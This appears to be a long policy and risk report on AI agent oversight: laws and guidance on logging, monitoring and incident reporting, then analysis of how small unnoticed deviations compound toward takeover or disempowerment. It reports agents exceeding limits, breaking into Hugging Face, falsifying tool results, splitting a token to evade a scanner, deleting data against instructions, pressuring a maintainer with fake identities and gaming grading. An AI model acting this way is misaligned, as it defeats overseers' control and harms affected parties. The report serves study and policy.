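The lack of a shared view also concentrates power, because developers know more than anyone else about how agents misbehave and decide what to publish. Assessors who control their own reports would weaken that advantage. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a description of the engagement's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues would let a company remove sensitive details but not findings that merely make it look bad, and would require assessors to say whether the missing material affects their conclusions.

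## What do laws and official guidance require, and is it followed?

Companies still largely decide for themselves what they record about their agents, how closely they monitor them and whom they tell when something goes wrong. The EU's main rules on these questions don't apply until December 2027, and the American state laws cover only the largest developers. Government agencies have published detailed advice on agents, but it is voluntary, and many organisations fall well short of it.

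| Text | Whom it covers | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI for listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: the most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
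| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Six-agency guidance on agents | Anyone who builds or uses agents | Published 1 May 2026 | None |
| US practices for control incidents | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, then deployers | Published October 2026 | None |
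| Company commitments | The company that makes them | Whenever it chooses | None, unless a law makes them enforceable |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, not by its permissions. An agent is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring and managing workers, marking exams, judging who qualifies for credit, policing, and keeping water, power or road traffic safe. AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift or a medical device is also high-risk if the product needs outside safety approval. There is an exception for minor supporting tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, unless the system profiles people.

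The online shop's coding agent is therefore not high-risk, even though it can take the whole shop offline. It would be high-risk if the shop used it to rank job applicants. The shop could then take on the heavier duties of a provider (the company that puts a system on the market), because the Act treats anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as its provider. Autonomy is not one of the Act's criteria for high-risk systems, although Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Act as classifying "high-autonomy agents" as high-risk.

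High-risk systems bring four duties that matter for agents:

- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- **Retention.** Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Human oversight.** Providers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override it and stop it. Deployers must give this job to people with the training and authority to do it.
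- **Serious incidents.** Providers must report them to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

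Several of these duties are less strict than they appear. The Act lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the missing detail, and their delays were one reason for postponing the rules. Six months of logs would also not have covered Anthropic's fourth break-in, which the company found after about seven months.

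The oversight duty requires providers to help people resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The approval experiments described earlier show how hard that is, so a company could have a trained person approve every action and still stop very little misbehaviour.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

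Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved both a commercial model and one that OpenAI used only internally.

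### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law therefore doesn't affect the online shop or most companies that build agents on someone else's model.

A developer above both thresholds must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send California's emergency office a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

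Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, in which case they must tell a suitable authority such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
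- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce it.

Few of the incidents of summer 2026 fit this list easily. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would have to qualify as deception. Some agents did falsify tool results, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and that this didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. The model that posted its results on GitHub would almost certainly not qualify. California may therefore learn little from SB 53 about the behaviour that comes before a disaster, although the quarterly summaries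 could cover some of it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. The biggest difference between the two laws is New York's shorter reporting deadline, which gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has happened.

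SB 53 also gives some voluntary promises legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face the same $1 million penalty as one that fails to report an incident. If OpenAI's framework included its target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes, missing that target could be a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

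### The advice of six cyber agencies

The most widely applicable advice on agents is the guidance that cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published on 1 May 2026. It is about 30 pages long and contains more than 100 recommendations. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists its five categories of risk:

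- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for example because it uses untested outside software or doesn't separate systems from one another.
- **Behaviour:** the agent acts in unexpected ways, or an attacker misleads it.
- **Structure:** the agent is connected to so many tools and systems that attackers have many ways in and a failure can spread.
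- **Accountability:** nobody can tell why the agent acted or whether its results are right.

The faulty login repair involved at least three of these. The sub-agent misread an outdated manual, the deployment tool accepted an incomplete test run, and an ordinary log would not have shown either mistake.

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), presents this advice as a way to limit agents' autonomy. The agencies also advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, use temporary credentials for sensitive actions and require a person's approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. Until methods for testing agents improve, they would rather organisations gave up some efficiency to keep actions reversible.

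The guidance goes further than the EU's rules on monitoring. It recommends examining an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and using independent systems to compare the agent's reports with the logs. In the shop's case, this would mean checking the agent's message that the tests passed against the record of which tests ran. According to Crowell & Moring, the guidance also recommends that developers, when designing agents, keep a trusted registry of approved agents and regularly check it against the systems that are running.

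None of this has legal force, but contracts could give it some. According to Crowell & Moring, the US Department of Defense plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and Congress wants these based on existing documents as far as possible. A contract clause proposed for the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, would make suppliers keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. Late discovery would be a problem here too. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, the agency responsible for the portal heard about it 84 days later. Under a 90-day rule, investigators would have had six days before the supplier could delete the evidence.

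### Ten practices for control incidents

The October guidance from three US agencies is a direct response to the break-ins of the summer. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and sets out ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
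| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the agencies are especially concerned with unreleased models and models whose safeguards developers have reduced. The practices "may also apply" to deployers, but the NSA's press release (NSA, 2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices.

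The agencies recommend giving agents the least access their task requires and, where possible, letting them reach the network only through a monitored gateway and a strict list of permitted sites. They also recommend single-use infrastructure, discarded after each run, and limits on communication between agents. Both measures are directly relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, where agents communicated through a shared package store. The agencies also advise organisations to look for places where an agent could leave something behind for later, and for ways to copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

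The agencies want operators to state the task's limits clearly in the agent's instructions, and Qu and colleagues found that doing so makes a large difference. But the agencies also tell security staff to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. According to Crowell & Moring, a company's agent deleted live data in spring 2026 while trying to fix a problem, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands.

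*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends outside monitoring tools to make sure that agents don't use tools or privileges they shouldn't have. The guidance also advises organisations to decide in advance how to respond to particular events, and to automate enforcement where they can. OpenAI's on-call staff had more discretion than this in June, when they let the hacking test continue after an alert.

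The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before an organisation relies on them, but they would use AI for this only where an action outside the test couldn't harm a critical system. Johnson interprets the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor AI, though the passage he quotes is about testing controls. That warning would apply to most of the industry. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

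The guidance also encourages companies to work with independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. Security firms have more experience with break-ins, but the Hugging Face investigation also depended on working out why the agents acted as they did, which is closer to METR's usual work.

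Organisations should retain and analyse evidence, then check that containment works before they let agents resume. Once executives know the risks, they should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Restarting deserves its own practice, since OpenAI's agents reached the open internet again a day after the company resumed testing in July.

**Notification.** A developer should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. It should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to it. Hugging Face could tell that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, so reporting channels would have helped only if Hugging Face had contacted every company likely to be responsible for the agent.

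In the guidance, the agencies ask organisations to score the severity of incidents and near-misses, but they leave a common scoring system for future work. Until one exists, one company could report an event as trivial that another would report as serious. NSA's press release also describes control incidents as having real-world impacts, while the formal definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. A company that followed the press release could leave out early, harmless cases that would warn it of a weakness.

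### The standards NIST has yet to finish

NIST also publishes a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays that would adapt the catalogue to AI. One would cover organisations that use a single agent, and another would cover those that use several agents together. The first discussion draft, released in January 2026, covered predictive AI, which makes forecasts or sorts data into categories. The two agent overlays were still proposals at that point.

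Other basic work is also unfinished. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the event, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information from the formal reports that companies send to a government body. The official account, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), was published in November and lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

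The unclear division of responsibilities is a practical problem for the online shop. If its agent leaks customer records, the shop holds the deployment log and the developer may hold the prompts, but both may be unsure of their obligations to each other.

NIST (2026) invited comments until 18 December on a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them. The catalogue should give companies a common vocabulary for prompt injection and similar threats. It is about attackers, so it will help less with an agent that oversteps on its own.

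### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a federal law for companies that develop the most advanced models. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

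The evaluators would matter most for monitoring, because they could examine records that companies now share only voluntarily. The waiting period would also give them time to test whether existing monitors still work on a stronger model before it plays a large part in the company's research.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. He meant that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain from rules that it also has to obey if the fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of its smaller rivals' revenue. For example, if the required assessments cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for a rival that earns $100 million.

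That is a reason to examine the plan's details, but not to reject it. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most small rivals, and the power to block training would most affect Anthropic and its closest competitors. The risk of capture would be greater if companies could choose their own evaluators or edit their reports.

### What no text specifies

| Text | Access | Logs | Monitoring | Stopping | Reporting |
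|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Protection against outside tampering | Automatic, kept at least six months | Deployers monitor use; trained people oversee it | People must be able to interrupt the system | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Security for model weights | No rule for agents' logs | The company's own framework, including internal use | No specific rule | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
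| Six-agency guidance | Least privilege; never broad access | A full trail of decisions, tool use and data access | Independent systems that also examine internal processes | Points where people can step in; reversible actions | Sharing information about threats |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Least privilege, permitted sites, single-use infrastructure | Collect and keep evidence | Monitor for unexpected activity and test the monitors | Rapid blocking or shutdown | Affected parties, government and the public |

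None of these texts sets a minimum detection rate or specifies what share of agents' activity a monitor must examine. Suppose misbehaviour is spread evenly across that activity, and a company's monitor examines a tenth of it and flags a fifth of the misbehaviour in that tenth. The company would catch at most 2% of all misbehaviour and still not miss any numerical target in the table.

Legal reporting deadlines don't limit how long a company can take to detect an incident, because they start only when the company learns of it. A company that took seven months to discover a reportable incident could tell the Californian authorities seven and a half months after it happened and still be on time. A company with poor monitoring will also find fewer incidents to report, so regulators could mistake it for a safe one.

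A fixed detection rate would be hard to write into law, since a company could meet it by testing its monitor on easy cases. Regulators could instead require companies to publish their coverage and results on cases planted by an outside assessor. The binding laws also don't require anyone to report near-misses or count minor deviations.

### How far organisations comply

Evidence on compliance comes mainly from surveys, which ask people about their own organisations. The most relevant, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), questioned 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, though this doesn't mean their agents can do anything without approval. Roughly three in ten would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a live system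 with nobody checking its work.

Only 49% of the respondents could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI accesses their data and systems. Since 70% had given AI this new freedom and 51% couldn't audit every action, at least 21% must have given AI this freedom without being able to audit everything it does (70% + 51% − 100%). 62% agreed that they had introduced AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

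Three-quarters of the organisations surveyed had seen at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without approval, about a quarter that one had reached data it shouldn't have seen, and about a quarter that one had started an action nobody had approved. The survey counts organisations, so these figures don't measure how often an individual agent misbehaves. Organisations with good logs may report more problems because they notice more.

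Only a quarter of respondents chose defining exactly what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice, even though most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, but rarely do. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to one another, so it profits when companies want tighter limits. Still, his explanation fits Anthropic's usage data, in which most Claude Code users had at some point bypassed or loosened permission checks.

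With 1,100 respondents, chance alone would shift these percentages by only about three points either way. Larger errors could arise if the people who answer such surveys are not typical or do not know what their agents can do.

Other sources suggest the same but give less detail. According to a figure cited by Crowell & Moring, 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for their agents. The firm also cites a forecast from the research company Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that not many organisations have updated their incident plans for AI. He is a lawyer who advises companies on such plans, but he gives no numbers.

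Developers have more resources than most of these organisations, but they fell short of similar advice before the October practices appeared. Security experts cited by Johnson say companies lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring in the tests that led to the summer's break-ins. Some of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Anthropic found only four serious break-ins when it searched its own transcripts, so the higher estimates can be right only if many more happened at other companies or Anthropic's search missed many.

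## How could many small, unnoticed deviations cause serious harm?

An agent that reads one file too many, or skips a check that would have passed anyway, does almost no damage. The argument that such deviations could still lead to serious harm has four premises:

1. Agents take a very large number of actions.
2. A small share of those actions go beyond what anyone authorised.
3. Some of these deviations go unnoticed.
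4. Their effects add up or spread faster than people correct them.

The first three are hard to dispute. Anthropic alone has hundreds of millions of transcripts, agents sometimes overstep even in realistic tests, and good monitors still miss some cases.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a billion unnoticed spelling mistakes would satisfy the first three without hurting anyone. Many faults also disappear without anyone noticing them. If an agent wrongly gives itself access to a database, that access ends when the credential expires, and a programmer who rewrites an old page removes its errors.

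There are at least five ways small deviations could cause serious harm before anyone corrects them. Each requires different conditions, so a safeguard against one may not work against another.

### Addition

A billing agent that overcharges a million customers by 50 cents each takes $500,000. Few customers would spot the error, and fewer would complain. Harm adds up like this only if most of the errors are in the same direction and each is too small to prompt a complaint.

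Addition is the slowest of the five routes, because doubling the number of affected customers only doubles the harm. The company can also refund the money once someone finds the mistake. The danger is greater when nobody can reverse the total harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares the build-up of AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. Leaked information adds up similarly. If a support agent reveals one harmless detail about a company's network in each of 10,000 conversations, an attacker who collects the details may be able to map the network.

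### Shared faults

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use copies of the same agent to order medicines, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing in any given week. On average, one copy fails per week, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same week is 0.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. But if one shared fault causes every failure, there is a 0.1% chance each week that all 1,000 fail together, and a 99.9% chance that none do.

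Faults shared by copies of an AI agent are dangerous when a common cause, such as the same model or software update, can make the copies fail together, and when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over time. For example, a hospital that runs out of a medicine can borrow some from a neighbouring hospital, but not if that hospital has run out too.

Shared faults also give less warning. If failures were independent, the hospitals would see about 52 a year and could learn from them. With a shared fault, there is a 95% chance (0.999⁵²) of no failures in a given year, so the more dangerous arrangement would usually have the better record.

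### Combination

A sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each action would be acceptable on its own. OpenAI describes a model that was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions. It tried to get them from the system that evaluated the submissions. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner.

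Disguising a password looks suspicious even by itself. But programs split and join text all the time, so checking commands one at a time could easily let both steps through.

Small deviations combine to cause harm when no single check both covers all the relevant steps and tests for the limit they break. Checking every combination is impractical because a session of 100 actions contains 4,950 pairs, and one of 1,000 actions contains 499,500. A monitor that reviews whole trajectories can catch a harmful combination, but not when the steps are taken by agents at different companies.

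Unlike addition, combination needs neither large numbers nor much time. One agent could do the damage in an afternoon.

### Spread

A deviation spreads when later work builds on it. The online shop's agent might switch off a password check to make a test pass, and a second agent might then use that file as a template for the staff login. Repairing the first file would still leave the staff login without a password check.

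Faults can also spread through data and training material. If an agent invents a delivery date and enters it in a database, other agents will treat it as fact and plan around it. If a developer trains its next model on transcripts in which agents skipped tests and still got full marks, that model can learn to skip tests too. Kasirzadeh calls this pattern an error cascade, in which several systems build on one system's mistake and amplify it.

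Other contestants quickly adopted the method that OpenAI's model posted on GitHub without permission, but that method was good. A faulty method would spread as far only if it looked just as good and people or agents copied it faster than anyone removed it.

### Relaxed review

People tend to check less after several months without trouble. Suppose the shop releases 1,000 changes a month, 10 of which contain a serious fault, and its reviewer catches 90% of the faults in the changes they read.

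| Share of changes reviewed | Faults found per month | Faults missed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.1 |

As review falls from 100% to 10%, the number of faults found drops from nine a month to about one, although the agent has not improved. That drop might persuade a manager to cut review again. The fault rate among reviewed changes is a better guide, because it stays at 0.9%.

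Reviewing less is reasonable if the agent really has improved. It becomes dangerous when checking falls faster than the agent's fault rate. Relaxed review does damage indirectly, by letting through more deviations that can cause harm through the other four routes.

### A formula for spread

Epidemiologists describe a disease by the average number of people each patient infects. The same idea gives a rough model of how deviations spread. Let R be the average number of further deviations that each missed one causes before someone corrects it. Ten missed deviations then cause 10R more, which cause 10R² more, and so on:

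total = 10 + 10R + 10R² + … = 10 / (1 − R)

The total is 20 if R is 0.5 and 100 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

A longer delay raises R because it gives each fault more time to cause others. If a fault causes r new ones per day and survives for T days, then

R = r × T

The table uses r = 0.1, or one new fault every ten days. Its last column shows 10 × T / (1 − R), the number of uncorrected faults that would exist at any time if agents also introduced ten fresh ones every day.

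| Days until correction | R | Total from ten faults | Uncorrected at any time, with ten fresh faults a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 100 | 900 |
| 10 | 1.0 | No limit | No limit |

Increasing the delay from five days to nine produces five times as many faults in total, and at ten days the total has no limit. Anthropic took about seven months, or 210 days, to find its fourth break-in. With a delay that long, R stays below 1 only if each fault causes fewer than one further fault in 210 days.

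A check that catches a share c of new faults as soon as they appear also helps, because it reduces R to r × T × (1 − c). If the delay is 20 days, R is 2 without the check, so the check must catch more than half of new faults to bring R below 1.

The delay that matters is the time until someone corrects a deviation, which can be longer than the time until someone discovers it. OpenAI found its agents' message board in June but let the test continue, so it gained little from the discovery.

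The formula doesn't account for how serious each fault is, although 100 misspelt labels matter less than one disabled password check. It also omits the limit on how many files a fault can reach, so "no limit" means that the fault could reach everything within its range. Faults can also die out by chance: if the number of further faults each one causes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, a chain that starts with ten faults will still die out about 14% of the time.

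An average can also hide the fact that a few faults cause most of the others. If one fault in a shared template causes 900 more, and another 999 faults cause none, the average, R, is 0.9. Protecting the template would then help far more than speeding up correction everywhere.

Finally, the formula treats R as fixed, but someone who discovers one copy of a fault may search for all the others, which would make R fall sharply. Much of the disagreement about serious harm is over whether people would react in time.

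### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could gradually escape human control.

In the first scenario, AI becomes very good at reaching measurable goals, and the measures drift away from what people want. For example, a police force could reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by making it harder to report. Training a system by trial and error on the number of reports doesn't favour prevention. People can improve the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complex for human reasoning to correct. Christiano expects there may be no single moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a time.

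This failure can happen with little misbehaviour, since each system does what scores well on its operator's measure. The gap between that measure and its purpose goes unnoticed. A monitor that compared the police system's actions with its instructions might find nothing wrong.

The second failure involves systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well to get it. Such a system would be useful and look harmless until so much depended on automation that people couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Christiano thinks this failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In 2019 he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

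In this case, the unnoticed problem is a motive rather than a series of small deviations. A system waiting for a chance to act on that motive would commit few deviations, so counting them could give false comfort. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

### His warning of November 2026

Christiano's opening claim in three public lectures in Toronto was that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and nobody can stop them. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers the chance "something like a coin flip". In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence,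 meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if development didn't slow.

Paul Christiano's emphasis has changed since 2019. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is AI taking over more of AI research, which could make progress extremely fast.

Unnoticed misbehaviour still plays a secondary role. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, argued that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, he said recent incidents were evidence that such training could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done. He also doubts that companies assess risk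 well enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

One of Christiano's main examples, though, was the agent that invented identities to pressure a GitHub maintainer into accepting malicious code. The agent acted boldly, and AISI's staff discovered it within days. The example supports the claim that agents will break rules to succeed at a task, but not the claim that small deviations build up unseen. If AI research accelerated enough and produced systems with the wrong goals, Christiano's warning could be right even if monitors caught every small deviation.

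### Accumulating damage and gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh contrasts sudden catastrophes with what she calls accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI has made manipulation, security breaches and mass surveillance routine, automation has destroyed many jobs, and governments have eroded basic rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation prevents people from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Society might have survived any of these problems separately, but each one reduces society's ability to correct the next. Every round of damage raises R in the formula.

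Most of this harm would be visible. People notice blackouts and lost jobs, and much of the damage comes from people misusing AI rather than from agents exceeding their instructions. The way these problems combine may go unnoticed, because separate bodies track separate risks. Kasirzadeh therefore wants the bodies that oversee each sector to share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

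She also answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is far more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. However, countries can also use these connections to help one another, for example by sending engineers or medicine. Her scenario is a thought experiment that shows how a collapse could happen, without estimating how likely it is.

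*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could cause serious harm without misbehaving. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. For over a century, about 60% of economic output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would depend less on people. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which need taxes less and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

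People could gradually lose control to AI through decisions that are each sensible. A company might replace its accountants because AI is cheaper, and a ministry might let AI draft regulations because it is faster. This can happen while every AI system does exactly what its operator asked, so even a monitor that caught all misbehaviour would flag nothing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single responsible agent or defining event. It concludes that much of managing this risk would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

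Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the process may not be enough to stop it, because a remedy in one place can create a weakness in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use those profits to influence laws and public opinion.

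To detect such a drift, a government would have to measure something other than misbehaviour. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a much less dramatic future, in which AI's transformative effects take decades, people and organisations mostly remain in control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of many jobs. They think the best protection against catastrophe is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

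If they are right, the fourth premise usually fails. Agents would still make some mistakes that monitors miss, but slow adoption would give people time to find faults before they spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate probabilities. They describe what they see as the median outcome, which leaves room for serious risks. Christiano's estimate of about 10% over the next year could be correct even if the most likely outcome is that nothing of the kind happens. His estimate of about 50% over three years is much harder to reconcile with their view.

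In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that their framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI repeatedly improving itself. Christiano fears such a break. The two therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI research will accelerate, and better figures on monitors' detection rates wouldn't settle that.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, argues that a gradual start doesn't show that a technology will behave like earlier ones. In the formula for spread, if R is 1.1, a first round of ten faults leads to a round of about 26 after ten steps and more than 1,100 after fifty. The early figures would look much the same whether growth was about to level off or continue. A slow start is therefore weak evidence about whether AI's effects will keep growing.

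### Would errors cancel out, or people catch them?

If a billing agent overcharges some customers and undercharges others, the errors may nearly cancel out. With a million bills, each wrong by 50 cents in a random direction, the net total would typically be about $500 (0.5 × √1,000,000), compared with $500,000 if every error went the same way.

But copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake, and even a slight imbalance in the errors matters. If 51% of them were overcharges, the company would take $10,000 too much on average. Training can also push errors in one direction. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks is more likely to report unfinished work as done than to report finished work as incomplete. And some harms never cancel out, because locking one customer out of an account doesn't make up for letting a thief into another.

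Serious harm is often difficult to hide in software, so people should notice and respond before it grows. As Reid and colleagues point out, programs can check the results of software work, and errors surface quickly. Errors can be harder to notice in law, where someone qualified has to judge the work, and in long-term planning, where there may be no right answer to compare a plan with. An early mistake in such a plan can affect every later step.

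People may also learn of the harm from the system that caused it. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. Correcting only the visible failures can then leave the hidden ones in place, as Google found when it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning.

Even conspicuous acts can take time to become public. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists further cases that emerged in early September. One was an attack by OpenAI's agents on a software repository, which happened before the Hugging Face break-in in July.

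Societies adapt by passing laws, forming movements and abandoning technologies that do too much damage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. He argues that they leave out conflict and organised opposition, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without seriously resisting.

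Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss how governments might restrain the economy before arguing that this could backfire. But Jedlička has found a real gap, because both accounts explain how correction could fail without showing that it would usually be weaker than the damage.

Christiano replies that institutions may not have enough time. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. A capable system could also recruit human allies and make it unclear whether AI, a company or the government was to blame for a crisis. He wants developers to slow down now, while governments and companies build better ways to slow down later.

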